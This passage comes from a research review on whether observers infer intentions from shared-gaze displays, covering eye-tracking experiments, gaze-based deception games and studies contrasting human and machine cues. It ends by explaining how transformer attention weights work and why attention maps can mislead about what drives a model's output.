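| D'Angelo and Gergle, puzzle | Speed, accuracy, wording | Whether partners understood "this one" |
| Müller, puzzle | Speed, errors, wording, ratings, eye movements | Delay before acting on the cursor |
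| Mueller and colleagues, moving window | Speed, errors, how closely the window followed the cursor | Willingness to follow the cursor |
| D'Angelo and Gergle, hidden objects | Speed, search patterns, wording, ratings | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, oval search | Speed, errors, ratings | None |
| Akkil and Isokoski, driving video | Correct predictions, confidence | The driver's next turn |

If partners work faster when they see each other's gaze, that is weak evidence that they read intention in it, because a gaze cursor can speed up a search by showing where a partner has already looked. Shorter descriptions are somewhat better evidence, since "this one" works only if the listener takes the speaker's look as pointing. Even then, the speaker's purpose is only to draw attention to an object, and the speaker has made it explicit.

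People can also follow a cursor without thinking about their partner. "I couldn't help but follow it," one participant said of the path in D'Angelo and Gergle's search study. In Müller's puzzles, half of the novices were free to move pieces as they chose, while the others had to follow instructions. When experts used speech or the mouse, the novices who were free to act moved more independently of where the expert was looking than the others did. With a gaze display, the two groups did not reliably differ in the three seconds before a move. Several novices said that the cursor had drawn them along almost automatically. A moving dot may capture attention even if it doesn't represent anyone's gaze.

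The delays Müller found are the best evidence in this group that viewers think about purpose. If Müller's explanation is right, novices hesitated because they couldn't tell whether each look was a request. They wondered about the expert's intentions, then, but did not reliably settle on one. They had good reason to wonder, because they knew that the expert had the solution and was using the cursor to guide them.

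Reviews of the field don't fill the gap. D'Angelo and Schneider (2021), in *Shared Gaze Visualizations in Collaborative Interactions*, complain that researchers use so many different terms, displays and methods that their results are hard to compare. Kahlon, Law and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze sharing*, a survey of 28 papers on education, introduce the technology by listing benefits such as shorter tasks, lower workload and a stronger sense of the other person's presence. Someone could get all of these benefits and still be wrong about what a partner is trying to do.

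Golrang and Sharma (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment Drives Attention*, tracked the eyes of 182 pairs of programmers across three studies while they debugged code. They measured how often partners looked at the same place and used pupil size to estimate how similar their mental effort was. Successful pairs scored higher on both measures, and changes in shared effort tended to predict changes in shared looking. Software feedback based on both measures improved pairs' performance more than feedback based on only one. This is a further reason not to read too much into where people look, since two programmers can look at the same line when only one is thinking about the bug, and a gaze display would not show the difference.

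## Experiments in which observers guess a task, choice or plan from a gaze display

The collaborative experiments rarely recorded what a partner wanted, so they can't show whether anyone interpreted the partner's gaze correctly. Another group of studies can test this, because the researchers know what a person chose, planned or was trying to find out. They show that person's gaze to an observer and count how often the observer guesses correctly, as Akkil and Isokoski did with their driving video.

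### Guessing which pattern someone prefers

Foulsham and Lock (2015), in *How the eyes tell lies*, tested 20 people one after another. Each participant first looked at sets of four abstract patterns and pressed a button for the one they liked best, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They did not yet know that anyone would see the recording. They then watched the previous participant's gaze, replayed as a red dot moving over the same four patterns, and guessed which pattern that participant had chosen. Finally, they chose among patterns again, this time trying to mislead the next guesser.

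When the dot showed honest gaze, guessers were right on 62% of trials. On the third of trials where they saw no dot, they were still right about 40% of the time, probably because some patterns are more attractive than others. The manager could likewise guess that a thirty-day notice clause would bother a colleague without seeing where she looked. The no-dot trials are therefore a better baseline than the 25% expected from random guessing, and compared with them, seeing the gaze added about 22 percentage points.

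Foulsham and Lock then showed the same recordings to 20 new people who had not made any of the choices themselves. These people also guessed far better with honest gaze than without it, but without it they did no better than chance. Perhaps the first group guessed better without it because they had just made similar choices.

Of the new guessers, 70% said they had picked the pattern the dot visited most, and 70% mentioned the pattern it visited last. Foulsham and Lock also built a simple statistical model whose only input was the share of fixations on each pattern. It was right on 78% of honest trials, more often than the human guessers. When the model and the guesser were both wrong, they made the same mistake 62% of the time.

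So most of the guessers' success could come from one rule, that people choose what they look at most. Someone can apply this rule without thinking about why people look where they do. Foulsham and Lock write that the guessers could read minds, but they accept that learned associations of this kind might explain the result.

### When the eyes are meant to mislead

In the last part of the experiment, participants still pressed the button for the pattern they preferred, but tried to hide their preference by controlling where they looked. They spread their looks more evenly and favoured the pattern diagonally opposite the one they wanted, especially with their final look. Guessers, who did not know about the deception, fell to about 27% correct. This was lower than the 40% they scored without seeing gaze, but the difference was not reliable and did not recur with the new guessers. The safer conclusion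 is that misleading gaze removed the benefit of seeing gaze but did not make guesses worse than those made without gaze.

Some participants may have looked around normally in the misleading trials and then pressed the wrong button. Foulsham and Lock asked 74 people online to choose among the same patterns. These raters' favourites matched the honest choices fairly well (a correlation of 0.64) but hardly matched the misleading ones (0.12). However, participants did look differently in at least the trials where they chose the pattern that the online raters liked best. Only 25% of their fixations landed on that pattern in misleading trials, against 45% in honest ones.

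The new guessers later learned that some recordings were deceptive and tried to pick them out, but did no better than chance. Four of the 20 said they were guessing, while most of the others said they could recognise deception by eye movements that were too quick or erratic. Even when the guessers correctly identified a trial as deceptive, they found the preferred pattern only 25% of the time.

Hausfeld, Hesler and Goldlücke, in *Strategic Gaze*, gave people a financial reason to make their gaze easy or hard to read. Two players each chose one of four boxes on a screen, and whichever box the first player looked at turned red. In a hide-and-seek game, the second player (the seeker) won if both chose the same box, and the first player (the hider) won if they chose different ones. Seekers who saw no gaze were right 29% of the time. Seekers who saw recordings of gaze that had not been shown to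 any opponent of the hider were right 51% of the time. When hiders knew that the seeker was watching live, seekers were right only 25% to 29% of the time.

In a second game, both players won by choosing the same box, and being watched had the opposite effect. Second players matched the first player's choice 83% of the time when they saw recorded gaze, and more than 90% of the time when the first player knew the second was watching. In a third game, both players won by choosing different boxes. Live gaze gave no advantage over recordings, possibly because a long look at one box could mean "I'll take this" or "you take this".

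Most hiders who were being watched looked at all four boxes. A few bluffed by looking at a single box and then choosing another. When the computer had told hiders in advance which box to choose, bluffing won 90% of the time, compared with the 75% expected by chance. But this figure comes from only 20 rounds, and bluffing did not clearly help hiders who chose their own box.

### Guessing what someone was asked to do

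In these games the right answer was always one of the places on the screen. The marks show a person's task less directly, because the observer has to work out why the person looked at those places.

Yarbus thought that records of people's eye movements could partly reveal their thoughts. Greene, Liu and Wolfe tested this in 2012, in an experiment that *What Am I Looking at?* (van Wermeskerken, Litchfield and van Gog, 2017) describes. People looked at photographs to memorise them, to work out which decade they came from, to judge how well the people in them knew one another, or to judge how wealthy those people were. Human judges then saw the path of the eyes drawn over each photograph and tried to name the task. They did no better than chance, and neither did the researchers' software.

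Judges did much better in *Eye can read your mind* (Zelinsky, Peng and Samaras, 2013). Participants searched for either a teddy bear or a butterfly among other objects, and the judges saw scan paths from displays that contained neither. The judges identified every bear searcher and 77% of the butterfly searchers. Van Wermeskerken and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25%, but with only two possible targets, a guess should be right half the time, which makes the butterfly result less striking, though still good.

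Bahle, Mills and Dodd (2017), in *Human classifier*, point out that Zelinsky and colleagues' judges also received substantial training, including advice to check which object the searcher looked at first and which one longest. The judges' task was easier too, since a person hunting for a teddy bear will tend to look at things that resemble one. By contrast, someone judging people's wealth and someone judging how well they know each other may both spend most of their time looking at the people.

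In *Defending Yarbus*, Borji and Itti (2014) replied that Greene and colleagues had given up too soon. Borji, Lennartz and Pomplun (2015) report that Borji and Itti recovered the task from Greene and colleagues' data, and *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis* describes another reanalysis that succeeded with more powerful algorithms. Borji and Itti also recorded people's eye movements as they looked at 15 scenes with each of Yarbus's seven instructions. Their software identified the instruction 24% of the time, compared with 14% by chance.

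This reply shows that eye movements contain some information about the task, but not that people can see it, so the finding that human judges failed still holds. A manager looking at colours on a contract is in the same position as those judges.

Bahle and colleagues tested whether untrained people could do better. They showed 110 students the recorded gaze of people searching a scene for a small hidden letter, memorising the scene, or rating how pleasant it was. The students recognised searching 62% of the time (chance was 33%) when they saw still circles on a black background, with larger circles for longer fixations. With the scene visible behind the circles, this fell to 45%. The students may have tried to make sense of the objects under the circles, which were irrelevant because the letter could have been anywhere. Memorising was harder to recognise, with a best result of 41% when the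 students saw a moving dot with the scene visible. Each task's recordings came from one person, so the students may partly have been responding to that person's habits.

### Predicting a plan in a board game

A plan is closer to what the manager wants to know, because it concerns what someone will do later. In the game Ticket to Ride, players claim train routes on a map while hiding which cities they want to connect. For *Evaluating Real-Time Gaze Representations to Infer Intentions in Competitive Turn-Based Strategy Games*, Newn, Velloso and colleagues (2017) recorded players who did not know anyone could see their gaze. Then 27 spectators watched short clips with the gaze drawn over the map in one of nine ways. They marked on paper the area that interested the player and any routes they thought the player meant to claim.

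With a ring-shaped gaze cursor, 59% of the routes that spectators marked were ones the player later built or had been considering, and spectators found 47% of all such routes. A live heatmap did nearly as well, at 57% and 41%. The worst display, a shifting polygon around the places the player had recently looked at, scored 20% and 8%. The heatmap was best overall for marking the player's area of interest. But the researchers defined that area mainly from the player's gaze, so a high score shows that spectators knew where the player had looked, rather than what the player intended.

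The paper reports that spectators had a "remarkable ability to infer intent", but every clip included gaze, so the results cannot show how well they would have done without it. Spectators also used other clues, such as which cards the player picked up. Each display appeared in only three clips, so some of the differences between displays may come from the clips.

A later experiment, which Newn, Allison and colleagues (2018) report in *Looks can be deceiving*, makes up for some of this. Players were better at working out an opponent's plans when they could see the opponent's gaze live. Players who knew that they were being tracked changed how they looked in order to hide their plans, with varying success. This agrees with the results for patterns and boxes, in a game with much richer plans. (The same group has also worked on an agent that states intentions in words, which a later section discusses.)

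### What a still picture leaves out

Most of the successful guesses described so far came from moving displays. Van Wermeskerken and colleagues compared moving and still displays. Their participants looked at Ilya Repin's painting *The Unexpected Visitor*, which shows a man coming home to his family. They had to estimate the people's ages, remember where the objects were, or estimate how long the visitor had been away. In the first two experiments, students did all three tasks and then tried to name the task behind recordings of their own and other people's gaze. In the third, people recruited online judged only other people's gaze.

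| Experiment | Moving display | Still display, fixations joined by lines | Still display, no lines | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (44 students) | 70% | 57% | not tested | 25% |
| 2 (106 students) | 68% | 59% | not tested | 25% |
| 3 (57 people online) | 71% | 68% | 66% | 33% |

The figures for the second experiment average two groups. One group knew about the guessing test in advance, but this made no difference. Students were not reliably better at naming the task from their own gaze than from someone else's, and they could barely tell the two apart. They probably relied on a general idea of how a person would look at the painting for each task, rather than on memory.

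In the third experiment, the type of display made a reliable difference for only one of the three tasks, estimating how long the visitor had been away. Accuracy for that task was 61% with the moving display, 54% with lines and 46% without lines. Without lines, people mistook it for estimating ages slightly more often than they got it right. Both tasks draw the eyes to faces. Movement helped because the tasks differ mainly in how often the eyes jump from one face to another, which they do more when someone is estimating the time away. For the task of remembering objects, about 90% of guesses were right with every display, because hardly anyone doing that task looks at the faces.

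A typical gaze heatmap, like the one of the colleague's reading, leaves out the order of the looks, as the display without lines does. If she was going back and forth between clause 14 and the price to compare them, the heatmap would not show it. The live heatmap in Newn and colleagues' spectator study lost less of this order, because it covered only the last two seconds of play and its spots changed as the player's gaze moved. Its good results are therefore weak evidence about a heatmap that adds up a whole reading.

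A finished heatmap can show how long someone looked at each option, but not which one they looked at last. Total time is enough to apply the rule that people choose what they look at most, and adding the last fixation did not reliably improve Foulsham and Lock's model. In Hausfeld and colleagues' games, the last look mattered more. In recordings from the matching game, always choosing the box that the first player looked at longest would have been right 84% of the time, while always choosing the last box they looked at would have been right 94% of the time. In hide-and-seek, the figures were 61% and 72%.

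### When viewers are right, and when they are only sure

People read gaze well when the possible purposes would send the eyes to different places, when they know what those purposes are, and when the person they are watching has no reason to hide anything. The colleague probably has no reason to hide anything from the manager. But where the colleague looks probably won't reveal the purpose, because wanting to change clause 14, wanting to copy it and struggling to understand it would all turn the same clause red.

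Few of these studies measured confidence, so it is harder to tell when viewers are confident and wrong. But a display can evidently give people a feeling of insight that their guesses don't bear out. In Newn and colleagues' study, spectators rated how well they could predict the player's intentions. They gave the same average rating, 6.2 out of 10, to a display of single fixations and to one that joined recent fixations with lines, yet 50% of the routes they marked were right with the lines and 30% with the single fixations. They also rated a soft red spotlight as the most informative of the nine displays, although it was among the worst for helping them mark the area that interested the player.

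The guessers in nearly all of these experiments also had to choose from a list that contained the right answer. Van Wermeskerken and colleagues' first two experiments included a few recordings for which the list lacked the right task, but they left these out of their main analysis. The people recorded were doing something else with the painting, such as judging how well off the family was, so the correct response was "none of these". Students gave that response only 30% to 39% of the time, depending on the group. In most of the remaining cases they must have matched the gaze to a purpose that the person did not have. They may have been unsure, and even "none of these" implied that the person had some task. But the manager has no list, and nothing on either screen indicates that the right answer might be missing from the ones that come to mind.

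## Experiments that change only whether the cue is said to come from a person or a machine

In the experiments described so far, viewers always knew that the marks came from a person's eyes. Psychologists have also shown people identical marks and changed only whether they said the marks came from a person or a machine, but apparently no one has done this with a language model as the machine.

### One red cursor, three explanations

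Dawson, Kingstone and Foulsham (2021), in *Theory of mind affects the interpretation of another person's focus of attention*, gave people a task that eye-tracking researchers often have to do by hand. When the video from a wearable eye tracker shows the gaze cursor near an object but not on it, someone must decide whether the wearer was looking at that object.

The researchers used 20 scenes from a university campus, half with a person in profile and half with an object such as a ball. The pictures were 930 pixels wide, and each had a red cursor either at the edge of the face or object, or 15, 30, 45 or 60 pixels away from it. Viewers saw each scene once and answered yes or no to the question "Is this a 'hit'?"

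The first 426 viewers learned how eye tracking works and read that the cursor showed where somebody was looking. Each extra 15 pixels cut the hit rate by roughly 20%, but even at the two greatest distances they counted the cursor as on a face 20% to 25% of the time. At the same distance, the chance of a hit was 10% to 15% higher for a face than for an object.

These viewers may have reasoned that people tend to look at faces, so a cursor close to a face probably belonged on it. But the faces may have caught the viewers' own attention, in which case the source of the cursor would not matter. To separate these explanations, Dawson and colleagues showed the scenes to 100 new people and told them that a computer had placed the cursor at random. These people were much stricter, and moving the cursor 15 pixels from the edge cut their hit rate by roughly 80%. The advantage for faces was no longer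 statistically significant, though only narrowly (p = .055).

Because a random cursor lacks a goal as well as a mind, the researchers told a further 100 people that the cursor showed the choices of a computer vision system designed to find faces and other objects. This group was about as strict as the group with the random cursor, and it noticeably favoured faces only when the cursor was 15 or 30 pixels away. Averaged over all distances, the preference for faces was reliably stronger for human gaze than for either computer source, and the two computer sources did not reliably differ. These comparisons included only the 108 people from the human gaze group who had seen the same small circle as everyone else.

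Dawson and colleagues conclude that "observers attach minds to representations of other people's gaze", even when no eyes are visible. If people read heatmaps of contracts the same way, the manager may mentally correct errors in the colleague's heatmap without noticing. For example, if tracking error left a red patch between clauses 13 and 14, the manager would probably assign it to whichever clause a careful reader would worry about. If the same patch appeared on the model's heatmap, the manager might not assign it to either clause.

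### What a "hit" can tell us

The three groups differed in more than what they believed about the cursor. The human gaze group was recruited online and through posters at two universities, and three quarters were women. The other groups came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies, and fewer than 40% were women. Because the researchers did not assign people to the explanations at random, some of the difference in results could come from who was in each group. Regular survey-takers, for example, might be more literal when asked whether a cursor is "on" something.

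The two groups also answered slightly different questions. People in the human gaze group judged whether someone was looking at the face, while those in the vision system group judged "whether the computer system has successfully located the target". A viewer in the vision system group could be certain the system was aiming for the face and still answer no because it had missed. So that group's strictness doesn't show that they saw no aim behind the cursor.

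A preference for faces is also harder to detect when people answer strictly. When people thought a computer had placed the cursor, they mostly accepted it at the edge and rejected it further out, whatever it was near. The preference for faces reappeared at the distances where they were most likely to be unsure. In the statistical models that Dawson and colleagues fitted to their data, the advantage for faces, measured as the logarithm of the odds of a "yes", was 1.90 with the vision system and 1.36 with human gaze. The models differ in structure, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they also suggest that the vision system group's preference for faces may have been weaker mainly because the group was less often unsure.

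A "hit" is a claim about where the person looked, and perhaps about what they processed. The researchers never asked viewers why the person was looking at the face or what the person would do next. Viewers could favour faces just by knowing that people often look at them, as someone who knows that moths gather at lamps can guess where a blurred moth was heading. This knowledge about people might well lead to thoughts about purpose, but the experiment did not test for them.

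### A dot that holds attention for longer

Other researchers have measured where people's attention goes, which is less deliberate than a yes-or-no answer. Gobel, Tufft and Richardson (2017), in *Social Beliefs and Visual Attention*, tested people who sat back to back with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. A red dot appeared briefly in one of four areas of the screen. Shortly afterwards, a blue square appeared in the same area or another, and the participant clicked a mouse as soon as they saw the square.

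In half of the blocks, participants believed that the dot showed where their partner had just been looking. In the other half, they believed that the computer had chosen the dot's position at random, which was true in every block. To make the story convincing, the researchers calibrated an eye tracker for both people and showed a message before each block saying whether the trackers were "connected". They left out 14 of the 63 participants, who had become suspicious of the partner or had not completed the task.

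People are usually a little slower to respond at a place their attention has recently left. Psychologists call this inhibition of return, and some think it makes searching more efficient by steering attention towards new places. Participants were 23 milliseconds slower at the dot's location than elsewhere when they thought the dot was their partner's gaze, and 12 milliseconds slower when they thought it was random. The dot was identical in both cases, so the belief roughly doubled its effect, though the evidence for the difference is moderate (p = .03).

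Wiese, Wykowska and colleagues (2012), in *I See What You Mean*, used pictures of faces instead. A woman's or a robot's face appeared in the middle of the screen, and its eyes moved to one side. A letter then appeared on the left or right, and participants pressed a key to identify it. People tend to respond faster when the face has looked towards the letter, even when, as here, the gaze does not predict where the letter will appear. This effect is called gaze cueing. Gobel and colleagues measured a slowing rather than a speeding up, but both effects show that attention went to the cued location.

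When participants had no special explanation, the woman's gaze sped them up by 14 milliseconds and the robot's by 5. The researchers then showed the same pictures to two new groups. They told one group that a human was controlling the robot's eyes, and the robot's gaze became as effective as the woman's. They told the other group that the woman was a mannequin, and her gaze became as weak as the robot's had been. A further experiment, in which participants reported where the letter was rather than what it was, showed the same pattern.

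*Beliefs about the Minds of Others Influence How We Process Sensory Information* (Wykowska, Wiese and colleagues, 2014) tested both explanations on the same 28 people. Participants saw only the robot's face, and were told in one session that a human controlled its eyes and in the other that the eyes followed a program. Electrical activity recorded from the scalp over the back of the head, about a tenth of a second after a letter appeared, showed a larger response when the letter was where the robot was looking, but only when participants believed a human controlled the eyes. The matching effect on reaction times was tiny.

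| Study | What people saw | Effect at the marked place if they believed a person was behind it | Effect if they did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gobel and colleagues | Red dot | 23 ms slower | 12 ms slower |
| Wiese and colleagues | Woman's face | 14 ms faster | 4 ms faster |
| Wiese and colleagues | Robot's face | 15 ms faster | 4 to 5 ms faster |
| Wykowska and colleagues | Robot's face | 3 ms faster | No reliable effect |

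### Why turning towards a place is not seeing a purpose there

In all of these tasks, people responded to a letter or a square, and nobody asked them about the source of the cue. Faster or slower responses show that their attention moved, but not that they thought the partner or the robot wanted anything at the cued place. In the gaze-cueing tasks there was little there to want, since the place was empty when the eyes moved.

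Beliefs could also change attention in ways unrelated to purpose. A dot connected to somebody in the room may simply be more interesting than a random one. Gobel's participants were also about 24 milliseconds slower overall, wherever the square appeared, when they thought the trackers were connected, perhaps because they were partly thinking about their partner. The researchers suggest arousal as a possible explanation, though they find it hard to see how it would enlarge the effect they measured. They also note that the square appeared at the dot's location in only a quarter of trials, so participants may have learned to expect it elsewhere. That could explain some of the slowing, but it doesn't easily explain why the slowing depended on what participants believed.

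Wiese and colleagues distinguish adopting the intentional stance from mentalizing. They use the first term for taking something to be capable of having intentions, and the second for the further step of working out which intention lies behind a particular look. Their experiments concern the stance, but intention attribution also requires mentalizing, because it concerns a purpose at one particular place.

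A second experiment by Gobel and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of the partner's purpose. All 45 participants now believed that the dot showed their partner's gaze. The researchers told some that the partner came from a wealthy family and attended a leading university, and others that the partner came from a poorer family and attended a low-ranked one. Participants believed that the partner was also looking for the blue square in half of the blocks and memorising pictures in the rest.

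When the partner supposedly had the same task, the dot slowed responses by 43 milliseconds with the high-ranking partner and 11 with the low-ranking one. When the tasks differed, the partner's rank made no difference (19 and 18 milliseconds). The researchers infer that people respond to what a partner is trying to do as well as to where the partner is looking. Participants did take the partner's task into account, but they had learned it from the instructions and did not need to infer it from the dot.

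In the first experiment, a dot that supposedly showed the low-ranking partner's gaze during a shared task had about the same effect as a random dot (11 and 12 milliseconds). Participants presumably did not doubt that this partner had a mind, but they may have thought the partner's gaze was not worth much attention. If so, a weak response to a machine's cue could also mean that people consider the machine unhelpful rather than mindless.

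A more practical reason not to rely on these results is the size of the effect. Ten milliseconds matter when someone has to identify a letter as soon as it flashes up, but a manager who studies a heatmap for a minute will look at clause 14 whether the heatmap is said to come from a person or a machine.

### The dispute over minds and gaze following

Some psychologists doubt that following another person's gaze depends much on thinking about that person's mind. In 2015 Geoff Cole, Daniel Smith and Mark Atkinson tested this with pictures in which a barrier sometimes blocked the person's view of the target. If viewers follow a gaze because they think the person sees something, a blocked gaze should have less effect, but viewers still followed it. Wiese and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kawai that found the opposite. The gaze of a drawn face affected viewers only when they believed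 the face could see the target's location.

In 2019, Alan Kingstone and colleagues ran a harder version of the test. They filmed an actor wearing two identical masks, one over his face and the other on the back of his head. When he turned sideways, one mask faced left and the other right, so viewers could tell where he was looking only by remembering which mask covered his face. Knowing this did not shift their attention. The researchers concluded that attributing a mental state is neither sufficient nor necessary for attention to follow gaze.

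Gustav Kuhn, Cole and others take a middle position in *Mental states modulate gaze following, but not automatically* (2018). When people had several seconds to look freely at a scene, their eyes reached an object sooner if someone in the picture could see it than if something blocked that person's view. When they had to respond quickly to a target on the object, whether the person could see the object made no difference. This suggests that people take account of what others can see, but more slowly and deliberately.

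Research with robots is just as divided. In *Can the robot "see" what I see?*, Morillo-Mendez, Stower and colleagues (2023) had 49 young adults face a robot that turned its head towards one of two screens. They concluded that the effect of the robot's gaze depends on the mental states people attribute to it. But *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes an experiment in which it made no difference whether the face was human or robotic. People followed either face's gaze more when it correctly predicted the target 80% of the time than when it was right half the time. The same review describes another study that found no difference between the effects of a human's and a robot's head movements.

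The critics' results don't contradict the finding that an explanation can strengthen gaze cueing. In the experiments by Wiese and colleagues, a supposed mannequin and an ordinary robot still shifted people's attention a little. So people can follow a gaze without attributing a mind to its source, and may follow it more strongly when they do attribute one. But the dispute makes reaction times a poor way to detect whether people are thinking about minds. This is partly why Dawson and colleagues, who include Kingstone, asked for an explicit judgement about the cursor. If Kuhn and colleagues are right that people consider other minds mainly when they have time, slow judgements are also a better guide to how an overseer would read a heatmap.

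### When the machine has eyes

Hechler and colleagues did ask participants to judge purpose. Participants watched an animated character look at blocks and decided whether it was requesting one. Before one half of the task, the researchers told each participant that the character's behaviour was based on recordings of human eye movements, and before the other half that an AI system had generated it. They recruited 170 people and analysed the answers of 125, after excluding those who doubted the explanations, failed a check on them or gave too many illogical or badly timed answers.

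The label had no reliable overall effect on how often people gave the character a block (p = .300). Eye contact affected this far more than the label did. Some statistical evidence suggested that the label mattered when the character's looks were ambiguous, but the differences were very small. When the character looked twice at the same block without making eye contact, people treated this as a request in 61.4% of trials under the human label and 59.9% under the AI label. When it made eye contact but looked at two different blocks, they did so in 77.3% and 76.6% of trials. Neither difference was reliable by itself, and the pattern was not reliable in either half of the session alone.

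The researchers suggest that participants may have treated both versions as having intentions without realising it, or that seeing eyes may trigger thoughts about minds regardless of the label. The task could also explain the result more simply. The instructions said that the character was building something and would sometimes need help, so participants knew its goal under both labels. The label "based on recordings of human eye movements" also only weakly suggests a person. Gobel's participants had a partner sitting behind them, but here the eye movements had been recorded earlier, so nobody wanted a block during the task.

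The label did lead people to expect, before each half, that the human version would communicate better and be easier and more enjoyable to deal with. After using each version, they rated the two about equally, but when asked at the end to compare them directly, they preferred the human version's communication and found it more natural. So people can describe two machines quite differently and still interpret the same movements in almost the same way.

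Eyes on a machine can be useful even when people don't think it has much of a mind. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2025), an industrial robot arm had a screen that showed a pair of simple eyes, an arrow or nothing. Participants had to predict which coloured square the arm would move to. Those who saw the eyes looked at the correct square sooner than those who saw no cue, but they did not make their predictions faster. The researchers had not told participants that the cues were informative, and many reported hardly using them. Their attention followed the robot's gaze without their drawing a conclusion from it.

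The same researchers then explained the cues in advance and repeated the experiment twice, with 42 people each time. *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust* (Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch, 2026) reports that reliable eyes now also helped people predict faster. In the first study, people took about 2.5 seconds on average to look at the correct square with eyes on the screen, 2.9 with arrows and 3.3 with no cue. In the second, they took 2.5, 2.6 and 3.0 seconds. People did fairly consistently better with eyes than with no cue, but most differences between eyes and arrows were not statistically reliable. With only 14 people per group, the studies could easily have missed a modest difference.

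Twice in the middle of the session, the eyes or arrows pointed to one square and the arm went to another. The advantage of the eyes disappeared in the trials that followed and then mostly returned. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the robot between about 2 and 3 for mental abilities such as planning and barely above 1 for feelings such as pain. They still used its eyes to predict its next movement, but they could have done so without thinking that the robot wanted to reach the blue square. They had learned that the arm goes where the eyes point, and the same rule works for arrows.

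*Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze* (Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues) tested whether children infer another kind of purpose, a preference, from gaze. 58 Italian children, aged three to five, watched short videos in which a girl or a humanoid robot looked out at the viewer and then at one of two objects. After each video, the researchers asked, "Which object does the robot/girl like?" and also which object the child liked. The children's answers about the girl matched her gaze an average of 1.95 times out of 3. Their answers about the robot matched its gaze an average of 1.53 times, almost exactly what guessing would give.

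Adults behave differently. *Theory of Mind Abilities Predict Robot's Gaze Effects on Object Preference* (Manzi, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) found that adults in the same kind of task used both the human's gaze and the robot's to judge what each preferred. Adults may have more experience of machines built to behave like people. They may also treat the robot as a character, as someone might say what a puppet likes without believing that it likes anything. The adult result is more relevant to overseers. It suggests that people will say what a machine prefers when asked, but not that they would consider the question unprompted.

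Adults may take longer to interpret a robot's gaze than a human's, even when they reach the same answer. The six experiments in *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction*, by Tidoni, Holle and colleagues, separated judgements about where an agent was looking from judgements about its mental content, meaning what it was looking at or was going to do. People inferred mental content faster for humans than for robots. As in the studies with children, the label and the appearance changed together, so the difference could come from how a robot looks or from what people believe about it.

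### Which of the rival predictions fits

The simplest of the four theories set out earlier is that people see a purpose in anything that resembles a gaze display. The experiments with cursors and dots are evidence against it, because people responded differently to identical marks depending on how the marks were explained. The results from Hechler and colleagues fit the theory much better, probably because viewers can see that an animated face is looking at something, whereas a red dot has no particular meaning until someone explains it. An attention map has no eyes, so it is more like the dot, and the manager's reading of it should depend more on the label than the answers of Hechler's participants did.

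The experiments that changed only the explanation don't show that people must believe in a mind, because the sources supposed to have a mind were always human. When people hear that a human controls a robot's eyes, they learn that a mind is involved, but also that the looks will follow human habits and that another person may be worth attending to. Any of these could explain their responses. To separate them, an experimenter would need a source that viewers believe to be a machine with a mind. The experimenter could use a language model, since people disagree about whether such systems have minds, and compare the responses of those who think they do with those who don't.

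The cursor experiment does not clearly refute the weaker idea that a goal is enough, even though people judged the vision system's cursor much like a random one. The system's stated goal was to find faces and other objects alike, so viewers had no obvious reason to expect it to favour faces. The question about success also invited strict answers. The robot arm fits the idea somewhat better, because people used its eyes to anticipate what it would do while rating it low for feelings. But they could have done this equally well by following the rule about eyes and arms.

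People do not seem to project their own interests onto every marked place. If they did, the random cursor should have produced the same preference for faces as human gaze, but it produced little or none. People might still project when they believe that the source resembles them, by asking themselves what they would have been looking at. Manzi and colleagues found some evidence against this too. The children tended to think that the girl liked the object she looked at, but they did not tend to prefer it themselves, so they were not simply reporting their own taste as hers. Similarly, a manager who finds clause 14 harmless can still conclude that the colleague is worried about it.

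## What attention weights and saliency scores measure, and how they differ from gaze

In most of the experiments just described, no machine had produced the marks, so nobody could be right or wrong about what a machine was doing. The colours on the manager's second screen do come from a model, but whether they justify any conclusion about clause 14 depends on what the underlying numbers measure.

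### How an attention head sets its weights

Inside a transformer, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates. An attention head helps to update it by collecting information from other tokens, using this formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The head first multiplies each token's vector by three tables of learned numbers to produce three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query represents the kind of information the token needs, the key represents the kind it has, and the value represents the information it passes on. Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values respectively, with one row per token.

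The small T means that K's rows become columns, so that QKᵀ contains a score for every pairing of a query with a key. Each query and key has d entries, and dividing by the square root of d stops the scores from growing just because the vectors have more entries. Softmax then turns each row of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, so scores of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

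These are the attention weights, and an attention map shows only them. In the formula's last step, the head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. Only this sum goes on to the rest of the model.

### Why the reddest word can contribute least

Suppose an attention head collects information for the last token before the model's answer and gives weight to only three tokens in clause 14.

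| Token | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Size of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| "thirty" | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| "notice" | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The full stop is dark red on the attention map and "thirty" is pale, but the full stop contributes the least of the three, and "thirty" contributes nearly six times as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured contributions in this way in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. They ran 992 Wikipedia passages through BERT, an early transformer that adds a special token to mark the end of a passage. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads give this token a lot of weight. But the token contributed little, because its value vector tended to be short where its weight was large (a rank correlation of −0.69). The pattern was weaker for commas and full stops (−0.25).

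For the other tokens, weight and length were almost uncorrelated (−0.06), so the weights of ordinary words don't mislead as systematically. But they still leave out the length of the value vectors, which in BERT tended to be much shorter for common words than for rare ones. The weights hardly depended on how common a word was, so an attention map could show "the" and "termination" in the same colour even when the head takes far less from "the".

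The manager can't tell how much a word influenced the recommendation even from the size of its contribution. Contributions are vectors, so two large ones can cancel out if they point in opposite directions. Later layers can also amplify a small contribution or discard a large one.

### Two heads that average to a map neither of them has

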